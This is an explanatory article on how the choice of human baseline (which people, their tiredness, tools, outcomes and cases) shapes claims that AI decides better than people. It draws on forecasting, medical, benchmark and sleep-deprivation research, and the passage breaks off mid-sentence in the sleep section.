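# Choosing the human baseline when claiming an AI decides better than people

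## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task, used for comparison with an AI's performance. Developers publish human baselines beside their models' scores, and researchers include them in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Regulators need them to decide whether a machine may do work previously done by people. Every claim that a system is "human-level", "superhuman" or "better than doctors" depends on a baseline, even if the speaker doesn't report one.

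For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Fifty-two of the reports had no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Even when a report includes a human score, it may not represent a typical person. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which models had quickly reached the top. For several of those tests, the human score was based on the majority vote of five paid workers on 100 sampled questions. All the workers had scored at or above the median in a training round, and a single person would usually do worse than the group.

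### The five parts of a claim

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, holds that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five tasks, diagnosis among them. Anyone who wants to test that sentence has to ask which physicians, whether they were fresh or at the end of a shift, what they could look up, what counted as a good result, and on which patients. The same five gaps open in any claim that an AI does better than people. It is incomplete until its author fills in:

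- which people (the reference population)
- in what state
- with what time, tools and incentives
- scored on which outcome
- over which cases

In forecasting, how an AI compares with people depends on which people are chosen. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the models of that time were about level with a human crowd but behind ten experts hired by the forecasting site Metaculus. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The experts' median score was 0.0225, against 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 model. But their mean was 0.1573, so the experts did better only when measured by the median.

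The gap has since nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a Metaculus tournament, a margin well within chance. Yet four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. "AI forecasts about as well as professionals" is therefore a fair summary of the team result, but it describes those four people poorly, even allowing for some luck in who came top. The comparison also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

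Whether an AI decides better than people can depend on the state those people are in. In an invented example, caseworkers in a benefits office decide whether applicants qualify for a payment. They are right in 90% of cases when rested and 80% when tired, while an AI is right in 85%. The claim that the AI decides better than people is therefore true of tired staff but false of rested staff. A claim about the office as it actually runs also requires the share of applications that tired staff decide. If that share is *t*, the office is right in 90 − 10*t* percent of cases, and the AI is more accurate only when *t* is more than one half.

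Elicitation is testers' term for the time, tools and incentives that a person or an AI receives so that a test shows what they can do. Kang and colleagues measured its effect by showing people pictures either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question either before or after the picture. People were right 66.9% of the time when they glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, compared with 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. The lower score is an extreme, since no employer would make staff work from an 80-millisecond glimpse. But benchmark reports almost never describe the viewing conditions, so readers cannot tell how far a given human score is from that extreme.

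A human baseline also depends on the tools people can use. In a Microsoft test on difficult published cases, physicians' correct diagnoses rose from 22% to 36% once they could consult references, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Unequal conditions can also put the AI at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of experimenters who provide people with instructions and practice trials but give a model only the question.

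The outcome is easy to overlook because the easiest thing to score is often a step towards what people care about. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this point against the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. An AI support tool there improved the written record of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

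The choice of cases can also affect the result. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, reported that John Whyte, who heads the association, objected that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations. The mix matters even among real test items. Kang and colleagues looked at the questions that eleven strong models got right and the majority of unhurried people got wrong. Three of the ten benchmarks supplied 76% of those questions but only 30% of the test. Some details in those benchmarks' large pictures may have been too small to make out on the participants' screens. Drawing more heavily on those three benchmarks would raise the models' scores relative to people's without any change in the models or the people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the party making the claim often picks the tasks.

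Reporting rules have begun to cover some details of human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between their test and the AI's.

### Four statistical terms

Published comparisons lean on a few terms that recur throughout the subject. The examples here come from the benefits office.

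| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The source of the correct answer for scoring both people and AI | The finding of a senior panel that investigates each application in full |
| Rate ratio | The AI's rate of bad outcomes divided by the human rate | 15 wrong decisions per 100, against 20 for tired staff, gives 0.75, or 25% fewer |
| Effect size | The difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread | Rest adds 10 points; if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is 1 |
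| Confidence interval | A range around an estimate that allows for chance in the sample; 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value | 85% right on 100 test cases gives a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 92% |

The rate ratio, an AI's error rate divided by the human error rate, depends on which people are the baseline. An AI that makes 15 errors per 100 has a ratio of 1.5 against rested staff, who make 10, and 0.75 against staff who make 20. It therefore makes 50% more mistakes than the first group and 25% fewer than the second.

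The interval in the last row contains both 80% and 90%, so a test on 100 cases could not show whether this AI is better or worse than either group of staff. With 1,000 cases, the interval shrinks to about 83% to 87%, which excludes both figures. Human scores have intervals too, and some of those in SuperGLUE were based on 100 questions. Kang and colleagues found a gap of 14.0 points between their easiest and hardest viewing conditions, with a 95% interval of 12.5 to 15.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

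A reference standard can contain errors that confidence intervals don't show. If the senior panel that sets the standard shares the caseworkers' habits, an AI that is right where they are all wrong will be scored as wrong.

### Three decisions that need different baselines

An organisation considering replacing its current practice with an AI needs the status-quo baseline, which is how people perform in practice. This includes people who are tired, distracted, impaired or careless, because the AI would replace their decisions too. The organisation has to measure this baseline on its own cases, with the tools its staff actually have. It also has to test the AI as it will be used, which may mean with a person checking its work.

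A regulator that authorises a system usually asks whether it meets the standard of conduct that the law or a profession expects of a person. That calls for a capable-human baseline, which is how competent people perform when rested, attentive, motivated and properly equipped. British law on self-driving vehicles requires ministers to frame safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and also so that the roads become safer than they would otherwise be (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The first requirement uses a capable-human baseline, and the second uses the status quo.

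The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet chosen a human baseline for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with an approach it describes as inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. According to the passage quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a device might have to match either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is close to a capable-human baseline and the median clinician to the status quo, so a device could pass one test and fail the other. The paper also leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

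Researchers measuring an AI's general capability have no particular workplace to compare it with, so they need to specify a population of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. The result would be the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning.

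Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population as the baseline, because AI researchers so often test whoever is easy to recruit. No one has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate its scores from those of people who took the tests. The resulting baseline covers a wider population but is estimated rather than measured.

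The benefits office example shows why no single number can serve all three decisions. Suppose tired staff handle 70% of applications, so that the office is right in 83% of cases. The AI, at 85%, is two points better than current practice but five points below the 90% expected of a rested, competent caseworker. Suppose also that 1,000 representative adults with no training in benefit rules try the same applications, and 950 of them score below 85%. The AI is then at the 95th percentile of that sample. This is informative about its general ability but does not help the office decide whether to replace trained staff. Burnell and colleagues warn that their tests cannot substitute for testing a system in the work it will do. The three human figures also change for different reasons. Shorter shifts, for example, would raise the 83% but would not affect the 90% or the scores of the adults in the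 sample.

### Baselines set too low and too high

A baseline is too low, or deflated, when it understates human performance in the use that the claim concerns, which makes the AI look better. It is too high, or inflated, when it overstates that performance, which makes the AI look worse. If a vendor offers to take over all the work of the benefits office and quotes 80% as the human figure, the AI's lead grows from two points to five. If the staff union quotes 90%, the AI trails by five points.

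The union's 90% is the right number for a regulator who asks whether the AI meets the standard of a competent caseworker, and the vendor's 80% is right for an office that wants the AI only for its night shift. Whether a baseline is too high or too low therefore depends on its use. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Participants in the study by Kang and colleagues could not zoom in, and they reached at most 60.6% on a sample of the questions. A baseline of 98.95% would be too high for a job in which people see each picture once at a fixed size, and 60.6% would be too low for one in which they can enlarge it.

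### People as they are, or people as they should be

Two intuitions pull against each other here, and both have good reasons behind them.

On one view, the fair comparison is with people as they are, because a decision-maker can only choose among real alternatives and no office has staff who never tire. If the benefits office turns the AI down because rested staff would do better, it keeps its tired staff, who make two more wrong decisions in every 100 than the AI would. Applicants then suffer from those errors because the office held the AI to a standard its own staff do not meet.

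The opposing view compares machines with people working as well as they should. Having careless colleagues does not excuse a careless caseworker, and the standard for deciding about other people's lives should not fall as the existing staff get worse. Tiredness can be remedied, and if shorter shifts would raise the whole office to 90% accuracy, comparing the AI with exhausted staff makes a management failure look like a reason to buy software. The average also hides who gains and who loses, because the 30% of applicants whose files would have reached a rested caseworker get a less accurate decision from the AI.

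Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely whether human performance can actually be improved, how soon and at what cost. If the office will pay for shorter shifts next year, the status quo will be 90% by then, and both sides will agree on that number. If it will not, there is a stronger case for comparing the AI with the present staff when deciding whether to replace them, though the applicants who lose by the change still have the same complaint. The office could also send the AI only the files that would have reached tired staff and leave the rest with rested caseworkers, an option that a simple comparison of the AI with people leaves out. If accuracy in each group stayed the same, the office would be right in 86.5% of cases, which is better than the AI alone or the present staff alone.

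## Deciding which people to compare with

There are six main candidates for the reference population, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| Baseline | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| General public | A claim about general ability, or about tasks people do for themselves | Whether the AI could replace trained staff |
| Trained practitioners | A decision to replace those practitioners in their usual work | Whether the AI matches the best expertise available |
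| Specialists | A claim of expert performance within their specialty | Whether the AI improves on current practice where generalists do the work |
| Best individual | A claim that the AI beats everyone tested | How it compares with a typical person, or with better people nobody tested |
| Group deciding together | A decision to replace a panel or committee | How the AI compares with one person working alone |
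| Person using AI | A decision to give people the AI as a tool | How well the AI would do unsupervised |

People who call themselves experts may do no better at a task than people who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models had to work out whether the word "they" was singular or plural. Among native English speakers hired online, those who called themselves experts in the language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who did not were right 69.0%. Local students working in their second language scored 80.8%. According to the paper, the hiring site may not have made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A model that scored 75% would beat both groups of online workers but lose to the students. The aim was to compare models with student assistants, so *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* concludes that the online workers were unlikely to be a suitable group.

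### The general public

To measure general ability, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample that is a compromise between two aims. They sample widely to cover the full range of human ability. But they leave out children and adults without an upper secondary education, because they also want the results to bear on real work, which draws on knowledge that people mostly gain in adulthood and through schooling.

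In their scheme, an AI that scores above the sample's median on all ten mental faculties matches at least half the sample. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it would still be only one in eleven if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. An AI that falls short on one faculty therefore fails a test that about 90% of people would fail too.

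Romero and colleagues object to the idea of a single human level. A benchmark's human average reflects both how hard the questions are and who answered them, and it hides how widely those people differ. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70%, and leading models had reached 85–88% when the paper appeared. On other tests from the same period, the best AI agents reached only 50–70% of human performance. Both results can be correct because they concern different people doing different tasks, but readers who see "above human level" in one headline and "below human level" in another will think one must be wrong.

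Their alternative is to place people and AI on common scales, one for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. A question's level on a scale depends on how rare success would be among the world's population. If *p* is the share of people who would answer correctly, the level is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub> *p*

where *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each step. With *B* = 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. An AI could then stand far above most people on the knowledge scale and below them on another, with no overall verdict needed.

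The scales are not ready for use. Their levels are comparable only if *B*, the factor by which each step up reduces the number of people who can succeed, is the same on every scale. The researchers' estimates of *B* range from about 32 for the volume of material in a task to about 1 for comprehension, where a step up rules out almost no one.

The estimates of world performance are also weak in places. To check them, the researchers gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the models' error was 12 to 16 points. Their TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted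 subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83. The models' adjustments thus seem to have made the estimates worse on the test where content and countries varied more, and the world's population is more varied than either sample. The case against a single human level doesn't depend on this method, though, and developers can act on it now by publishing separate results for each ability and group of people.

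### Practitioners and specialists

When an AI would take over existing work, its accuracy should be compared with the share of all decisions that the people now doing the work get right, rather than with the average of their individual accuracy rates. Suppose an office has two caseworkers. One handles 100 files and gets 90% right, and the other handles 300 and gets 70% right. The average of their two rates is 80%, but the office gets only 75% of its files right. An AI that gets 78% right would improve the office's results even though it is less accurate than the average caseworker.

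Specialists make a stricter baseline, but only within their own field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample passage in which microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. The figures are illustrative, but they show how specialists can be little better than generalists on the parts of a test outside their field. To claim specialist performance across a test that spans several fields, a developer would have to compare the AI on each question with people from the relevant field.

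Sometimes the comparison is with a practitioner defined by a standard, such as the careful and competent driver of British law. Any participants will score below their real ability if they have too little preparation or motivation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that this can make the baseline artificially low.

### The best individual

Suppose people's scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. An AI that scores 80 is one standard deviation above the mean and beats about 84% of individuals. Now suppose the developer recruits five people and uses the best score as the human baseline. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected baseline is about 81.6, which is higher than the AI's score.

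The best score keeps rising as more people take the test:

| People tested | Expected best score | Chance that someone beats the AI's 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 75.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 78.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 81.6 | 58% |
| 10 | 85.4 | 82% |
| 100 | 95.1 | Almost certain |

A claim to have beaten the best human therefore means little unless readers know how many people were tested. Luck also affects who comes top. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in scores came from luck on the day, the winner among five people would average only 75.8 on a second test of equal difficulty, which is below the AI's score. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

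*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments in AI research, using the best expert attempt as the baseline. It recruited 24 experts for eight research problems, with at least two on each. People and models proposed experiments, and the same AI coder carried them out. The study then compared how much computing time each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

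The 24 experts worked on eight problems, an average of three experts per problem, and the best of three people is typically at about the 80th percentile of the population they come from. The result is good evidence that the model designs experiments better than a strong expert, at least on problems this quick to score, but weaker evidence that it does better than the best researchers in the field. The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage by setting the best human attempt against the model's average over six runs.

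Averaging several top performers is less erratic than relying on one, but the result then depends on how many are included. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) measured this effect on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website that combines mathematics with programming and publishes its members' solving times. The paper expressed each model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the human solving time of problems that the model gets right half the time. The human time for each problem was the geometric mean of the fastest solvers' times (very long times affect this less than an ordinary average), and the paper varied how many solvers to include.

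| Fastest solvers averaged | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 50 | 107.1 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon grows fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, although its answers are the same. When the baseline solvers are slower, every problem counts as longer, so the same answers produce a longer horizon. The choice of baseline also changes the order of the models. Claude ranks ahead of Gemini when the baseline is the ten fastest solvers, but behind it when the baseline is the twenty fastest.

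Much of the growth comes from weaknesses in the data. The site starts its clock when it publishes a problem, so a slow recorded time may come from a fast solver who started two days later. Holmes and Schmitt chose five solvers partly for this reason. Even then, only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the horizon of any of these models, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI. The 107-hour figure is best ignored, but a reader who saw it without the table could not know that.

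The highest baseline is one that no actual person has met. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Buckner called "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a linguist might require near-perfect grammatical judgements before crediting a model with human-like competence, while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. The simplest way to avoid this is to compare the AI's scores with those people achieved under the same conditions.

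### Groups deciding together

A group can do better than nearly all of its members. Suppose five people each answer yes-or-no questions, are right 70% of the time, and make their errors independently. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84%. An AI that is right 80% of the time beats each of the five but loses to their vote. In the same way, a model could fall short of the five-worker votes behind some of SuperGLUE's human scores and still do better than every worker alone.

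The gain depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose the five all give the same answer in a fraction *c* of cases and answer independently in the rest, with each person still right 70% of the time. Their vote is then right in 83.7 − 13.7*c* percent of cases. If *c* is one half, accuracy drops to 76.8%, and the AI is ahead once *c* passes about 0.27. Caseworkers who trained together and rely on the same manual could easily share errors to that extent. Discussion before the vote may correct some mistakes and spread others, so the only safe way to find a real panel's accuracy is to test it.

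Majority voting also lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If five people answer independently and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

A group baseline is appropriate when a group makes the decision in practice. If one caseworker normally decides each file, the office should not judge the AI against a panel of five unless it is prepared to pay for one. To make a comparison with a panel fair, the office might let the AI make several attempts and combine them, although runs of the same model are likely to share many errors.

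### People using AI

If caseworkers will go on making the decisions with an AI's advice, neither their accuracy alone nor the AI's predicts how well they will do together. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants, randomly assigned to have a chatbot's help or not, had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do in ten medical scenarios. Models of this kind score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, yet participants who relied on online searches or their own judgement did better than those who used the chatbots.

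*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of people and AI together should become a regular part of AI evaluation, mainly because benchmarks steer research. When developers compete to beat people working alone, they build systems that replace people, and they neglect skills an AI needs only when working with someone, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. *Position* cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

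The proposal keeps tests of AI alone as a first stage that requires few resources. A second stage would pair the AI with simulated users, and a third, for systems close to release, would use real participants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first experiment that gives real software problems to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people taking turns with AI. The measures would include how many problems each group solved, whether people accepted the right suggestions, and how well they worked without AI afterwards.

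Unlike the usual pair of scores, this design would show whether a team beats both of its members. But studies with real participants are slow and expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated participants probably understate the fatigue, bias and variety of real users. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and they say that measuring this skill is essential but still to be done. Until researchers measure it, a weak team result could mean that the AI is a bad partner or that its users were new to it.

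The measures can also disagree. If the AI alone solves more problems than the team, but people in the team learn more and keep control of the work, the choice depends on how much each outcome is worth. Kulveit and colleagues leave those weights to be set for each kind of collaboration.

### Which statistic to use

An organisation that would hand a whole workload to an AI needs the mean error rate per decision, because that determines how many errors it will make in total. A claim about individuals, such as "better than most radiologists", needs the percentage of them that the AI beats. Neither figure is enough when performance is uneven or when some errors do far more harm than others.

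*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) found an example of uneven AI performance in programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Contestants write programs for problems such as delivery routing, where no one knows the best possible answer. AtCoder encourages risk-taking by rating people with a formula that rewards excellent results and barely penalises poor ones. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini-high had a rating of 2104 under that formula, which put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance across the 40 problems put it only in the top 22.3%.

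The researchers then compared the model with people whose ratings were almost the same as its own, between 2050 and 2150. The model reached a performance of 2400, an outstanding result, on 5.0% of problems, compared with 4.0% for those people. But it reached 1600, a good result, on only 32.5%, compared with 56.2% for them. Its rate of good results was similar to that of contestants rated between 1600 and 1700. The model is long out of date, but the same formula would overrate any erratic contestant, so Imajuku and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the distribution for AI.

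The size of errors can matter more than their number. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with the nine entries that teams of PhD-level statisticians submitted to a 2016 competition. Without seeing the data, each entrant had to write one script to analyse 7,700 datasets, estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned and giving a 95% interval for each estimate. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The researchers gave the model the same instructions 20 times and ran each script it produced.

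Three of the 20 scripts failed to run. Five more made catastrophic errors, and the worst two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. Eight scripts were about as accurate as mid-ranked human entries, but no script matched the best teams. The intervals from those eight also contained the true value less often than those of most human entries. The standard deviation of the typical error was 0.029 across human entries and about 58 billion across the model's scripts, or 709 without the worst two.

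A mean is nearly useless here. The average error of the 17 scripts that ran is about 19 billion standard deviations, and two scripts account for almost all of it. Reporting that eight of 20 scripts were competitive is more informative, but it omits the extreme errors, and a buyer would need to know both.

The comparison of spreads is less even than it looks, because the human figure describes differences between teams that chose to enter and presumably checked their work, while the model's figure describes differences between repeated attempts by one system, with no one selecting among them. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Perrett and colleagues respond to the suggestion of better prompting by saying that it would measure the prompt writer's skill. That is a fair point about a model working alone, but a statistician using it as a tool could try each script on simulated data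 with a known answer, and would immediately notice an error of a billion standard deviations. The other four scripts might be more dangerous in practice, because they ran and did worse than the competitive eight, but their results weren't absurd enough that anyone would be sure to notice.

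## Deciding whether to compare with rested or tired people

The same caseworker can set a different baseline after a full night's sleep than at the end of a night shift. The size of the gap depends partly on the kind of work. Sleep loss badly damages sustained attention but on average harms reasoning much less, so tired people's scores on one task are a poor guide to their scores on another.

### How researchers study sleep loss

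Most laboratory experiments use total sleep deprivation, in which participants stay awake for at least one whole night. Others use sleep restriction, in which they sleep too little for several nights in a row. According to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, laboratories favour total deprivation largely because it often produces big impairments in less time. Restriction is closer to ordinary life. Rabat, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, point out that more workers are chronically short of sleep than go without it altogether.

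A person's alertness depends on how long they have been awake and on their body clock, which raises and lowers alertness over 24 hours. The body clock matters less in people who have slept enough. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested participants performed about equally well throughout a 16-hour day. Participants on a short sleep schedule, who had been up for 21 hours by early morning, were less vigilant and processed information more slowly. The effect also depends on the task. Rabat and colleagues limited 12 men to four hours in bed for seven nights and found that time of day affected their attention but not their performance on executive tasks, such as holding back a response. A baseline for "tired people" should therefore state how long they had been awake, how they had slept on previous nights and what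 time they took the test.

The standard test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance task. For ten minutes, a person watches for a signal that appears at unpredictable intervals and presses a button as soon as they see it. Researchers record the reaction times and count lapses, which are usually responses slower than half a second. The task needs no knowledge and leaves little room for strategy, so it is good at detecting a loss of sustained attention. A caseworker who has ten lapses may well miss a line in a bank statement, but the task doesn't measure judgement, such as how well they would weigh the evidence once they had read it.

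### Attention suffers more than reasoning

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined the results of 70 articles covering 1,533 people, most of whom had gone without sleep for 24 to 48 hours. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for each type of task, as an effect size. For simple attention, it gives the increase in lapses.

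| Type of task | Example | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Pressing a button when a signal appears | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Working memory | Holding a list of items in mind and checking a new one against it | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| Complex attention | Responding to some signals but not others | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Short-term memory | Recalling a list of words | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.65 |
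| Processing speed | Matching symbols to digits against the clock | 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
| Reasoning | Solving pattern puzzles | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |

Tiredness affects simple attention about six times as much as reasoning, and its effect on reasoning is small enough to be due to chance. But the reasoning estimate is based on only 12 results, which varied a good deal. On the same test of logical reasoning, a study of 61 people found that scores fell by 1.23 standard deviations, while a study of 76 found no fall.

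Researchers disagree about why sleep loss harms attention most. One theory is that dull tasks take more sustained effort than tired people can manage, whereas an absorbing problem holds their attention. Others argue that sleep loss specifically impairs the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is important for planning and self-control. If dullness is the main cause, a tired caseworker might do well on an unusual application and badly on the fortieth routine one, so a test using only interesting cases would overstate how well tired staff perform.

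Speed matters too. Lim and Dinges found that reaction times worsened about as much as accuracy within each type of task, but they note earlier evidence that tired people who can set their own pace sometimes slow down and keep their accuracy. In an office, this slowdown would cause a backlog rather than wrong decisions, so a comparison based only on accuracy would miss it.

### Deficits that people do not notice

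In *Sleep debt*, Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003) describe an experiment in which healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, with 13 people in each of the two shorter groups and nine in the longest. They took the vigilance task every two hours while awake. Lapses increased over the two weeks, fastest in the four-hour group. By the end, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people in a separate experiment who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two. Using the two-night figure for people who spend six hours in bed would therefore set the human baseline too low.

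Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings even though the four-hour group performed worse. Staff who have been short of sleep for weeks may therefore sincerely say they feel fine.

*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reports another experiment, which found a different pattern. For a week, 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group, but the five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed down at first and then levelled off. The two experiments leave open whether people keep getting worse under moderate sleep restriction. The five-hour and seven-hour groups had still not recovered after three nights of eight hours in bed, so one good night before the test may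 not be enough to rest the participants in a capable-human baseline.

Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, found that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others. A small group of volunteers could easily be more or less vulnerable than the staff they represent.

Williamson and Feyer compared sleep loss with alcohol in *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance* (2000). They kept 39 people awake for 28 hours and, separately, gave them measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, participants did at least as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After longer without sleep, their performance fell to the level of 0.1%. Someone who gets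 up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by 11 p.m., so this is an ordinary amount of tiredness. But the tests measured skills such as reaction time and tracking a moving target, so the results don't show that a tired caseworker applies benefit rules as badly as a drunk one.

People are also poor at judging whether lack of sleep or alcohol impairs them more. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, participants drove worse in a simulator without sleep than after drinking, but felt equally impaired by both.

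### From attention tests to decisions

Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making because the outcomes were too varied to combine. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) covers 25 such studies published since 2014, with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found that sleep loss made decisions worse and six found no significant effect. Three of those six concerned economic choices, such as whether to wait for a larger reward.

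The count supports the view that tired people often make worse decisions, but it weights small and large experiments equally and doesn't measure how much worse the decisions are. Most of the studies used tests of risk-taking or reward, often gambling games, and only two used complex, realistic decisions. Taking more risks is also not always a mistake. In one experiment, men took more risks after losing sleep and women took fewer, but that is weak evidence of whether either group would misread an application for benefits.

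"Decision-making" can also refer to very simple tasks. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues, 2026), 40 people held down a mouse button and released it when a picture appeared. In the easiest version they responded to every picture, in the next only to pictures of a certain colour, and in the hardest only to those that matched both a colour and a category, living or non-living. They took the test after a normal night, a night without sleep, three hours in bed and eight hours in bed.

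Errors rose on all three versions after the sleepless night. Three hours in bed restored accuracy on the easiest version only, and eight hours restored it on all three. No control group slept normally throughout, so practice may explain part of the recovery. The result is a reason not to treat people as rested just because they have had a short sleep and seem alert. It doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning holds up well, because even the hardest version was closer to what Lim and Dinges call complex attention than to reasoning.

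*Effects of Napping on Cognitive and Physical Performance* (Saddoud, Frikha and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect. In the study, 24 elite kung-fu athletes watched 30 fight scenes, each paused at a critical moment, and had three seconds to choose one of four actions. Experienced coaches had agreed on the right answers. The average score fell from 24.0 after normal sleep to 18.4 after 36 hours awake. The effect size was 2.52, compared with 0.98 on a test of sustained attention. The paper labels the scores as percentages, but guessing among four actions would give 25%, so they are probably the number right out of 30, which would mean a fall from 80% to 61%.

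An effect of 2.52 is more than three times the average effect on simple attention. Part of the reason may be that the athletes were so alike. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2, roughly what luck alone would produce if they were all equally skilled and the scenes equally hard:

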